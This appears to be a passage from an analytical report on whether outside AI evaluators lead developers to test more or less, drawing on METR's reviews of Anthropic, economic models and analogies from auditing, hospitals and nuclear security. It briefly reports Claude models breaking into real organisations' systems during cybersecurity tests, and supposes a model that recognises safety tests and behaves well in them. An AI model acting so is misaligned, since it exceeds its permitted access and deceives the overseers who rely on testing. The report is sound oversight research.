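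METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report under very different conditions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

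For the section on automated research, METR had the private version of the report and a large amount of other internal data. The private version was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in the private version was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way at the time.

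In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Both can be true, because a company sets an early-warning threshold so that it can react before the danger becomes serious. But a company that believes it is below the threshold has less reason to react.

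On the same day, METR published a separate assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, based on work inside the company between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key employees. It neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models, Brinsa reports, so the assessment relied on Anthropic's measurements.

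The main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks on a single scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models' scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers doubt about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure drops to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. One possible reason is that the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Overall, METR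 judged, though not unanimously, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher said staff used to skip some experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive at their own work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this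 as very weak evidence, because staff had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much.

The table lists METR's figures alongside those Anthropic had already published. The August figures compare research with AI to research without it, whereas the benchmark figures compare recent progress with past progress.

| Estimate | Date (2026) | Speed-up |
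|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public risk report | August | below 2 |
| Anthropic, private version | August | just below 2, possibly more |
| METR, from one indicator in the private version | published November | 1.97 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | before METR's assessment | 1.7 |
| METR, benchmark progress | November | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |

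The last two figures differ less than they appear to. Anthropic's 1.7 falls well inside METR's interval. According to Infobae, METR said its own number was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. METR had in effect repeated an internal measurement with later data that Anthropic already had.

Outsiders seem to have learned more from METR's assessment than insiders did. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied the day the assessment came out. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research, according to the statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating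 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its safety policy, and new steps to strengthen its safety and security practices.

So METR's figure of 1.9 mostly confirmed what Anthropic already believed, but it corrected the impression that the August report had left with the public, even though Anthropic's redactions prevented readers from checking much of the evidence. METR's estimate that AI caused most of the acceleration was its least certain result, but it may have been new to both the company and the public, since Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question.

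### A search that began with a request

An evaluator can prompt a discovery that someone else makes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. To disclose the incidents quickly, it used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed some.

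According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts to share with METR in August came across a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. They scanned it and found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as in the first scan. It first flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

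This is the best-documented case of an outside evaluation being followed by more internal testing. Anthropic's staff had to prepare their records for METR, and doing so exposed a gap in their earlier work, which led to the discovery of the fourth incident. METR did not find the incident itself and needed no special skill to prompt the discovery. The wider search found no further incidents, which gave Anthropic better grounds for thinking there were only four.

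All four incidents happened in tests that the same outside evaluation partner had built. UK AISI later reported a separate incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic said it planned to assess those transcripts too.

### The missing comparison

In each of these cases, the outside evaluators gave somebody new information. Finding out whether they also led developers to test more or less would require comparing how much each developer tested with how much it would have tested without them. Nobody can observe the latter directly, and developers rarely publish enough about their testing effort to show even how much they tested.

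A list of discoveries cannot fill the gap, as an invented example shows. In it, a developer's staff find one flaw for every 100 hours of testing, and outsiders find four flaws that the staff would have missed. The table shows what happens if the developer responds by changing how many hours its staff spend testing.

| Developer's response | Internal hours | Found by staff | Found by outsiders | Total |
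|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside testing | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Halves its own testing | 500 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Keeps it the same | 1,000 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Increases it by a fifth | 1,200 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

In the last three rows, the outside evaluators can publish the same report, with the same four genuine discoveries. But in one of those rows, the developer knows about fewer flaws than if no outsider had tested the model.

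The real cases leave the same uncertainty. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts clearly added to its first scan, but Anthropic might have widened the search later anyway, once the pressure to disclose quickly had passed. According to Mowshowitz's extracts from METR's acceleration assessment, the two Anthropic employees METR worked with most closely spent substantial time collecting data, doing analysis and giving feedback, and METR believed they were Anthropic's best-informed researchers on the subject. They may have done work that Anthropic would otherwise never have done, or they may have put off an internal study that would have reached the same answer.

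Comparing companies that invite outside evaluators with companies that don't would not help much in determining whether outside testing replaces internal testing. A developer that worries more about safety may well hire more internal testers and also admit more evaluators, so the two would rise together even if each outside test slightly reduced internal testing.

The published cases are also a selected group, and the selection could mislead in either direction, though some of it probably favors developers. Any of the four companies in the *Frontier Risk Report* could have withdrawn without an announcement before approving the use of its non-public information. METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. Anthropic could veto publication of the review of the February risk report,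 but METR was free throughout to say that the review was taking place, so a veto would have been hard to conceal.

Other selection effects may make outside evaluators look more useful than they are. A company has good reason to publicise a flaw that it fixed in one business day, and less reason to describe an outside test that took weeks of staff time and found nothing. If many such tests go unreported, the average outside evaluation adds less than the published ones suggest. METR's *Featured Research* lists its work with developers, including its investigation of the Hugging Face attack and its September test of Claude Opus 5.5, but a list of completed projects can't show how often outside tests find nothing.

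Better evidence would have to come from the developers' own records. For each model, a company could publish the staff hours and computing power it used to test each type of risk, and the date outsiders began to cover that risk. Suppose outsiders started testing biological safeguards but left another risk entirely to the company. If the company's work on biology then fell relative to its work on the other risk, the outsiders had probably displaced some of it, and if it rose, they had probably encouraged more. The comparison would still be imperfect, because companies tend to bring in outsiders for the risks that are already growing fastest, and they would probably have done more testing on those risks anyway.

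## Does a developer test less when outsiders test too?

Without records of how much effort developers put into testing, we can't directly measure whether they test less when outsiders test too. We can still use a simple model of their incentives to see what the answer depends on, and look at several other fields where two parties have long checked the same thing.

A developer might test less because an outsider may catch a flaw anyway, which economists call free-riding. It might instead test harder because it would suffer if an outsider found a flaw first, which is the discipline effect.

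### A model with one flaw

The model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. A new AI system has a serious flaw with probability π. The developer chooses x, the probability that its staff find the flaw if it exists, and pays cx²/2 for testing, so each further gain in x costs more than the last. An outsider independently finds the flaw with probability y. The flaw costs the developer nothing beyond the testing if its staff find it, P if only the outsider finds it, and D if nobody does.

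If the developer misses a flaw, the outsider may still find it, so a miss costs (1 − y)D + yP on average. The developer's expected cost is

π(1 − x)[(1 − y)D + yP] + cx²/2

A little more testing reduces the first term at the rate π[(1 − y)D + yP] and increases the second at the rate cx. The developer does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

x = π[(1 − y)D + yP]/c

A higher y puts more weight on P and less on D, so outside testing raises the developer's effort if P is greater than D and lowers it if P is smaller. The table uses π = 0.5 and c = 10. Total detection is the probability that somebody finds an existing flaw.

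| D | P | y | Developer's x | Total detection | Total detection if x had not changed | Developer's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | – | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 3.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.70 | 2.19 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 3.75 |
| 16 | – | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.80 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 4.20 |

At D = 8 and P = 2, the developer cuts its own detection rate from 0.40 to 0.25. This free-riding offsets part of the outsider's contribution, but total detection still rises from 0.40 to 0.625. At P = 12, the developer tests more than it did alone, and total detection reaches 0.75.

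The last two rows show that outside testing can lower the total share of flaws found. A developer with D = 16 finds 80% of flaws on its own. If an outsider who finds 25% also tests, and the developer loses nothing when the outsider finds a flaw first, the developer cuts its own testing so much that the total falls to 70%. The outsider would have to find 75% of flaws to bring the total back to 80%, and the developer would then find only 20%.

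With P = 0, a small amount of outside testing backfires whenever the developer would have found more than half of the flaws alone. The danger is therefore greatest for tests that a developer already does well. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, proves a related result for a team whose members all suffer the same punishment if an error gets past everyone. Each new member leads the others to make less effort, which can make the team less reliable. With the cost function used here, Cheng's condition for a larger team to be more reliable is that each member misses more than half of the errors.

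At D = 8, an outsider with P = 2 lowers the developer's expected cost from 3.20 to 2.19, while one with P = 12 raises it to 3.75. Throughout the model, outside testing saves the developer money exactly when P is below D, which is also when the developer tests less. A developer that cared only about these costs would therefore volunteer for evaluations that lead it to test less and avoid those that lead it to test more. In practice, inviting evaluators also earns goodwill from customers and governments, which may be worth more than the extra cost. Still, developers probably need some outside pressure to take part in evaluations that would make them test much more.

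### What the two costs mean for AI

D is the developer's own expected loss from an undiscovered flaw, which may be much smaller than the harm to everyone else. It includes legal claims, emergency repairs and lost customers, discounted for the chance that the flaw never causes visible trouble or that nobody traces the trouble to the developer. P includes a delayed launch, a hurried repair, the embarrassment of a critical report and any liability the finding creates.

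OpenAI needed one business day to fix the ChatGPT Agent flaws that US CAISI found, so P was probably small. D could have been large, since a criminal who found the same attack might have used it on customers. For flaws like these, the model predicts some free-riding.

METR's criticism of Anthropic's 16-person survey is a different case. If nobody had examined the survey, its poor wording might never have harmed Anthropic, so D was close to zero. METR's public criticism did Anthropic at least some harm, so Anthropic has more reason to design its next survey carefully if it expects METR to read it.

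Discipline should thus be strongest for mistakes that would otherwise go unnoticed, such as a weak argument in a risk report. Free-riding is more likely for flaws that would soon hurt the developer anyway, especially if outsiders report them privately and early. But such reports also let the developer fix a flaw before it harms anyone, so a larger P isn't always better.

A developer that finds a flaw itself still has to repair it or delay the launch. Including that cost would reduce x, because finding the flaw would be worth less. Including it would not change the comparison between P and D, since the developer would save the same amount in both cases.

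### Learning, overlap and inspection

The model leaves out what a developer learns from the outsider. UK AISI's detailed vulnerability reports, for instance, may have shown OpenAI's staff how to find similar weaknesses themselves. Such learning makes internal testing cheaper, which lowers c. In the table's second row, c would have to fall from 10 to 6.25 before the developer returned to its original x of 0.40. A single report is unlikely to cut testing costs by more than a third, but its lessons may remain useful for many later AI models.

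The model also assumes that both parties look for the same flaw. If an outsider finds only flaws that the developer's staff could never have found, the staff's own testing is no less valuable. Testing by a virology laboratory might therefore displace very little testing at a company without virologists. Replications of the developer's own benchmarks overlap much more with internal work, so they give the developer more room to free-ride.

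Working with outsiders also takes staff time. Two Anthropic employees, for example, helped METR with its acceleration assessment. If the staff who help outsiders would otherwise be testing, c rises and internal testing falls even without free-riding.

Finally, an outsider can inspect the developer's testing instead of looking for the flaw. Suppose the inspector imposes a penalty of s(1 − x), which is larger the less thorough the developer has been and applies whether or not a flaw exists. This adds s/c to the developer's x, whatever P and D are. In the table's second row, s = 1.5 would restore x to 0.40. Transluce's examination of OpenAI's alignment evaluations could work this way if a poor assessment has consequences for OpenAI.

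### Initiative under a well-informed superior

So far we have treated the developer as a single decision-maker, but the people who run safety tests are rarely the people who approve a release. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model this kind of relationship. A superior and a subordinate must choose among several projects whose payoffs neither knows at first. The subordinate learns the payoffs with probability e and the superior with probability E, and each must make more effort to raise their own probability.

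The superior has the right to decide, which Aghion and Tirole call "formal authority". If she learns the payoffs, she chooses the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever an informed subordinate proposes, because a project chosen without that information could be much worse. The subordinate then has effective control over the decision, or "real authority".

The subordinate gets a benefit b from his favourite project. If the superior chooses hers instead, he gets on average a fraction β of that benefit. Before the cost of his effort, his expected payoff is

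Eβb + (1 − E)eb

The subordinate's effort e appears only in the second term, because what he learns affects the decision only when the superior knows nothing. An extra unit of e is therefore worth (1 − E)b to him. If E rises from 0.2 to 0.6, that value halves, from 0.8b to 0.4b.

This value does not depend on β. At any given E, a subordinate who likes the superior's choices has the same reason to cut his effort as one who dislikes them, so good relations between a safety team and its executives would not be enough to prevent the effect.

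At an AI developer, the executives are the superiors and the safety team is the subordinate. An outside evaluator's report informs the executives with little effort on their part, which raises E. If the team expects the executives to follow the report, it has less reason to investigate the same question. The evaluators have no formal authority, since the developer still decides whether to release its model. But if a regulator could block releases based on outside tests, the whole company would be in the subordinate's position.

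Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with models of monitoring, in which both parties know beforehand what counts as wrongdoing and more checking makes the subordinate behave better. For example, a tax authority that checks more returns discourages cheating, and an owner who examines the accounts more often discourages embezzlement.

Safety work includes both kinds of task. An outsider can check whether a developer ran the tests its own policy requires or kept its monitoring systems on, which should make staff more careful. An open-ended search for unknown dangers relies more on initiative, which a well-informed superior may discourage. An outside evaluator could therefore strengthen internal safety work by checking compliance but weaken it by looking for new dangers.

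One remedy in the paper is to give the subordinate formal authority. The value of his effort then becomes (1 − βE)b, because the superior can no longer overrule him. With E = 0.6 and β = 0.5, that value rises from 0.4b to 0.7b. A developer could do the same by giving its safety team the power to stop a release even when an outside report is favourable. The executives would lose some control, which Aghion and Tirole treat as the trade-off for greater initiative.

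The paper also considers whether a subordinate would share information that made the superior's own investigation easier. He prefers to withhold it if β is smaller than e, meaning that he is fairly likely to find the answer himself and would do poorly under the superior's choice. Safety staff who distrust how executives will use an outside report may likewise be slow to help its writers.

These results are theoretical, and the basic model assumes the subordinate is indifferent to bonuses. Safety researchers may also keep investigating out of curiosity or professional pride, even when they expect executives to listen to someone else. The theory gives a reason to look for falling initiative inside developers, but no estimate of how far it would fall.

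### Guards who rely on other guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many American experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* describes Sagan's three mechanisms. In a common-mode error, a single fault defeats all the protections at once, as when one guard secretly works for the attackers. In social shirking, guards relax because they expect others to act. In overcompensation, people take greater risks because they feel safer.

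Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, reconstructs Sagan's illustration of shirking, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If the guards succeed or fail independently, two guards are together about 84% effective, five are only 56% effective, and six are completely ineffective.

Bunn then changes one assumption, so that each new guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead of subtracting a fixed amount. The force's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the multiplier is 0.95, effectiveness rises to almost 100% and stays there well beyond the largest number of guards Bunn plots. All three versions include shirking, but they imply very different numbers of guards to hire.

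Neither Sagan nor Bunn had measured these rates, and Bunn notes that no public data existed on how strong the effects were. The calculations are therefore weak evidence about how much free-riding occurs in AI, though two guards do better than one even with Sagan's pessimistic numbers. Adding evaluators would be a concern mainly if they all did the same job. OpenAI's four embedded assessors cover different subjects, so they aren't interchangeable.

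Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's mechanisms on a computer. Common-mode errors made security worse as the guard force grew, while shirking wasted effort and aggravated those errors. Overcompensation alone didn't make adding guards backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error. The simulation relies mostly on Sagan's hypotheses, so it can show what follows from them but can't test them.

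Two of these mechanisms could weaken AI testing even if the developer tests as much as before. A model that recognises safety tests and behaves well in them could mislead both internal and outside testers, which would be a common-mode error. A developer might also overcompensate by releasing a model with weaker safeguards because an outside group found no problems with it.

Bunn also describes the opposite effect. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. They might have stayed to fight if there had been more guards. Similarly, a small safety team that expects its executives to ignore it might investigate more if outside evaluators could support its findings.

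A laboratory experiment with random assignment gives firmer evidence that free-riding can happen. In *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, participants had several tasks, including monitoring an automated process. Some worked alone, some were told that a crewmate would monitor the same process in parallel, and a third group was also told that the experimenters would track each person's performance and report it back.

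Participants who knew only that they had a crewmate checked the automation significantly less than either of the other groups and were more likely to miss unexpected failures. Expecting individual feedback seems to have prevented much of this decline, which fits the discipline effect. But these were individuals in a laboratory, whereas a company sets budgets months ahead and its executives are responsible for the result whatever the individual testers do.

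How much people loaf also depends on their partner's reliability. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* reports that earlier experiments found no loafing when people worked with a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner could even lead people to work harder. A developer is thus more likely to rely on an evaluator it respects, such as METR or UK AISI, than on one it considers incompetent. Giving evaluators better access could increase free-riding by making them more reliable, although it also helps them find more.

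Bunn recommended using mock attacks to measure the effects of the number of guards. AI developers could run a similar experiment by hiding known faults in several test models, telling a random half of their internal teams that outsiders will test the same model, and comparing how many faults each half finds. This would measure how testers respond, but it would miss any later cut to their budgets.

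### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses in a paediatric hospital give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

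The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses almost always did one, but only 36 doses (1%) were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other. Double-checking was not clearly associated with fewer errors for these doses. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with a double check as without one (range of uncertainty 0.65 to 1.21).

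For the other 1,577 doses, a double check was optional, and nurses chose to do one 26% of the time. The odds of an error were 0.71 times as high with a check as without one, a statistically significant difference. The nurses who asked for a check may have been more careful in general. They may also have asked when they were unsure about a dose, in which case the comparison would understate the benefit.

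Other studies of double-checking are inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found 13 studies and rated only three as good quality. One of these three linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and one reported only how often nurses followed the rule. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites an older comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. This 29% reduction amounts to less than one error per 1,000 medicines, and the original researchers doubted that it mattered clinically.

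The hospital evidence measures errors rather than effort. If a mandatory double check achieves little, the first nurse may have become careless, the second may have simply agreed, or both may have worked carefully and found few errors to correct. The evidence therefore can't show that free-riding caused the disappointing results.

A required check can happen almost every time without being independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* points out that hospital records can show that a check was completed without showing how carefully it was done. An AI developer could likewise keep a promise to use an external evaluator by having one briefly review the developer's own conclusions. But an outside reviewer who starts from the developer's account can still do useful work by asking for the underlying records, as METR did with Anthropic's survey.

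The comparison is loose in other respects. A prescription normally states the right drug and dose, whereas testers may still disagree about the right answer at the end of an AI evaluation. Each check in the paediatric hospital took an average of 6.4 minutes, while an AI evaluation can take weeks. The checks still added up to 107 hours per 1,000 doses, which nurses could have spent on other care. Outside evaluations similarly take up the time of a developer's most knowledgeable staff.

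### Company accounts and their auditors

Financial reporting is closer to AI evaluation because a company's management and an outside firm test the same systems. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law, covers internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of a company's accounts. Under section 404(b), the outside auditor also tests these controls and gives an opinion that identifies the most severe weaknesses.

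Jean Bedard and Lynford Graham studied samples from several audit firms in 2004 and 2005. According to Bentley University's *The Value of Auditor Testing of Internal Controls*, auditors rather than management detected 72% of control deficiencies. Management often rated the deficiencies it found as less severe than the auditor did. Many companies with clean audit opinions had numerous control flaws.

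This suggests that a second tester can find a great deal, but the 72% covers only deficiencies that the companies had not yet remedied, so it excludes any that management found and repaired in time. Suppose management finds 60 flaws and repairs 45, and the auditor then finds 40 more that remain open. The auditor would have found 73% of the 55 open flaws, although management found 60% of all 100.

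The figure also doesn't show how hard management would have looked for weaknesses without an auditor. Management may have left the work to the auditors, or it may have tested more thoroughly because it expected them to report serious weaknesses publicly. The study covers the early years of the rule, when companies were still learning how to comply. The clearest lesson for AI is that if managers tend to play down their own findings, an outsider may be valuable for reclassifying the severity of known flaws as well as for finding new ones.

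American law also requires the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* examines the deficiencies that PCAOB inspectors found. In the cases it sampled, auditors had not properly carried out tests that might have found a material weakness, or had misjudged the importance of weaknesses they had already detected. None of the deficiencies indicated that an auditor had failed to identify or report an existing material weakness.

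Inspectors who look for poor testing can criticise an auditor even if the client's accounts turn out to be sound. The s(1 − x) term in the model represents this kind of inspection, and it raises effort regardless of P and D. AI evaluators could play the same role, but they would need agreed standards for a thorough test, which are much less developed for AI than for company accounts. A PCAOB inspection also has a regulator's power behind it, whereas an AI evaluator working under a voluntary agreement may have no way to impose consequences on a developer whose testing it finds poor.

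The PCAOB does not randomly select the audits it inspects, so its findings may not represent an audit firm's work as a whole. A firm that sees a deficiency as a one-off has less reason to change its general procedures. An AI developer could dismiss criticism of a single evaluation in the same way.

### Bug bounties and internal security teams

In a bug bounty, a software company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. P includes this payment and the cost of the repair. For a flaw that criminals could use to steal customers' data, D will usually be much larger than P, so under the model the company does less internal testing than it would without the bounty.

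The effect can be the opposite for minor flaws. Suppose a fixed bounty makes P equal to 2. A trivial flaw with D = 1 mattered little to the company before, but now an outsider may claim payment for it. With the earlier values of π and c, and y = 0.5, the company raises x for that flaw from 0.05 to 0.075. With the same bounty, x for a serious flaw with D = 8 falls from 0.40 to 0.25. A flat payment would therefore shift the security team's attention from serious flaws to trivial ones. Paying more for severe flaws reduces this distortion, but doesn't remove the free-riding unless P reaches D.

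A company has good reasons not to rely heavily on a bounty. The participants choose what to examine, and they may all prefer the same popular product. Someone who finds a valuable flaw might sell it to criminals instead of reporting it. Because the company can't be sure how much of its software outsiders have covered, it may keep y low in its planning.

Bounties suit some AI risks better than others. Anyone with an ordinary account can look for a jailbreak in a released model, and the developer can usually confirm a successful one by repeating it. Outsiders cannot look for misbehaviour in a model the developer is still training, because they have no access to it.

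## When do outsiders have reason to produce information a firm can use?

How much a developer tests depends partly on how likely outsiders are to find a flaw. But outsiders must decide whether a search is worthwhile, and economists have studied this decision closely in the stock market. Traders who research a company move its share price when they buy or sell, and the company's managers can learn from the price. Economists call the influence of outsiders' information on a firm's decisions the feedback effect. The firm does not hire or pay these traders, but under some conditions they still produce information it can use.

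### Why prices can't reveal everything

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) shows that prices cannot be perfectly informative when information is costly. If a share price instantly reflected everything that any trader knew, a trader who paid for research could not profit by trading on it, so nobody would pay for research. But if nobody did any research, the price would reveal nothing, and somebody could profit by doing some.

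In their model, a trader can pay to learn part of what determines a risky asset's return, while everyone else sees only its price. The asset's supply also varies randomly, so uninformed traders can't tell whether a high price reflects good news or a small supply. This noise lets informed traders keep some of their advantage. As more traders become informed, others can infer more from the price, and the advantage shrinks until the gain from research just covers its cost.

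Cheaper research makes prices more informative. More noise attracts just enough extra informed traders to cancel it out, so prices end up as informative as before. Each informed trader makes research less profitable for the rest, so traders' research efforts are strategic substitutes here.

### Research pays only if the project goes ahead

In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the asset's return does not depend on what its price reveals. *Incentives for Information Production in Markets where Prices Affect Real Investment* (Dow, Goldstein and Guembel, 2017) adds a manager who acts on the price. The manager can start a risky project or carry on as before. Traders can pay for a signal about the project that is right more often than not, and buy or sell the firm's shares. Other people trade for unrelated reasons, which partly hides the informed orders. A market maker, the dealer who fills all the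 orders, sees only their total and sets the price at the firm's expected value. The manager starts the project only if the price suggests it is better than carrying on.

If the manager cancels the project, its quality no longer affects the value of the shares, and a trader who researched it earns nothing from the research. Suppose the research costs 10 and is worth 20 to the trader if the project goes ahead, which happens with probability q. The research is then worth 20q on average, so the trader profits from it only if q is above 0.5. At q = 0.9 it is worth 18, but at q = 0.2 it is worth only 4, and the trader doesn't do it.

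Research can also change q. If the firm would start the project without any news, research sometimes gives it a reason to cancel, so q falls as more traders do research. Traders' efforts are then substitutes both because the price reveals more and because the project becomes less likely.

If the firm would start the project only after good news, more research makes the project more likely. Each trader's research can then make research more valuable for the others, which makes their efforts strategic complements. This table uses invented numbers to show how that can end in a collapse. Each trader is too small to affect q alone, and the expected gain is highest when about 200 traders do research.

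| Traders doing research | q | Gain if the project goes ahead | Expected gain | Expected gain if q falls by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 19 | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 0.6 | 18 | 10.8 | 9.7 |
| 300 | 0.7 | 13 | 9.1 | 8.2 |

If research costs 10, the number of informed traders can settle somewhere between 200 and 300. It can also settle at zero, because nobody gains from being the only one to research a project the firm won't start. If the project's prospects then worsen a little and q falls by a tenth, research no longer covers its cost, however many traders do it. Some traders stop researching, which makes the firm less likely to start the project, and so the rest stop too.

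In Dow and colleagues' numerical example of a whole economy of such firms, a 2.9% drop in the project's value lowers productivity by 1.3% if traders do the same amount of research, but by 11.6% if they adjust it. They chose parameter values near the point of collapse, where the effect is greatest.

Traders also have the least incentive to do research when it would most help the firm avoid a bad project or discover a good one. Suppose a project is equally likely to leave the firm 10 better off or 10 worse off than carrying on as before. The firm can't tell whether to start it, and perfect information would be worth 5 on average. If the project were instead equally likely to gain 18 or lose 2, the firm would start it anyway, and perfect information would be worth only 1. Yet traders have more reason to research the second project, because it is more likely to go ahead.

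In an earlier version of the paper, Dow, Goldstein and Guembel (2007) conclude from this that managers who tend to invest too much attract more research, since traders can count on their projects going ahead. The extra information can be worth more to shareholders than the bad investments cost them.

### When a firm fixes the problem

A trader with bad news about a company can borrow its shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. In November 2000, Coca-Cola's shares fell 8% in a day after a report that it was in talks to buy Quaker Oats, and another 2% the next day. Coca-Cola's board then rejected the purchase and the shares rebounded 8%, so traders who had sold because they thought the deal was a mistake lost money.

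*Feedback Effects, Asymmetric Trading, and the Limits to Arbitrage* (Edmans, Goldstein and Jiang, 2015) uses this case to introduce a model in which traders foresee such corrections. Suppose that a firm is worth 100 in good conditions and 60 in bad ones if it carries on as planned. Cutting back would make it worth 90 in good conditions and 70 in bad ones, which narrows the gap from 40 to 20. Knowing which conditions hold is therefore worth less to a trader if the firm cuts back. Expanding would make the firm worth 110 or 50, which widens the gap to 60 and makes that knowledge worth more.

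Their formulas turn these invented numbers into trading profits, assuming a 50% chance that an informed trader is in the market. Selling on bad news earns 11.1 on average if the manager ignores moderate selling, but 8.9 if the manager responds by cutting back. At a trading cost of 10, a trader who expects the manager to respond therefore keeps the bad news to herself. If she has good news, she still trades, because buying earns 13.3.

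Bad news therefore reaches prices more slowly than good news, and firms go ahead with some projects they would have cancelled if traders had revealed what they knew. This happens even though the manager wants only to make the firm more valuable. The firm still does better than it would by ignoring its share price.

The result depends on three conditions. First, the trader can't prove what she knows, so she can't convince the manager directly. Second, the manager can reverse the decision. When Hewlett-Packard announced in 2001 that it would buy Compaq, its board unanimously supported the deal and its shares fell 19%. They rose 17% when a board member who represented a large shareholder unexpectedly opposed it. Edmans and colleagues think traders would have sold less aggressively if they had foreseen his opposition. Third, the response to the trading makes the firm more valuable. If bad news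 instead drives away customers or lenders, selling becomes even more profitable for the trader.

### Could a share price carry news about AI safety?

Dow and colleagues point out that their mechanism does not apply to private firms. This would have ruled out Anthropic until 19 November 2026, when it listed on the Nasdaq after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Traders can now profit from researching Anthropic, and its managers can watch how the share price responds to their plans.

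But they are unlikely to learn much about the safety of a particular model this way. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Anthropic's shares rose more than 34% on the first day, which valued the company at around $2 trillion. A flaw that cost Anthropic $1 billion would lower that value by 0.05%, a change very hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Harm to other people affects the price only if investors expect it to cost the company money, for instance through lawsuits or lost customers.

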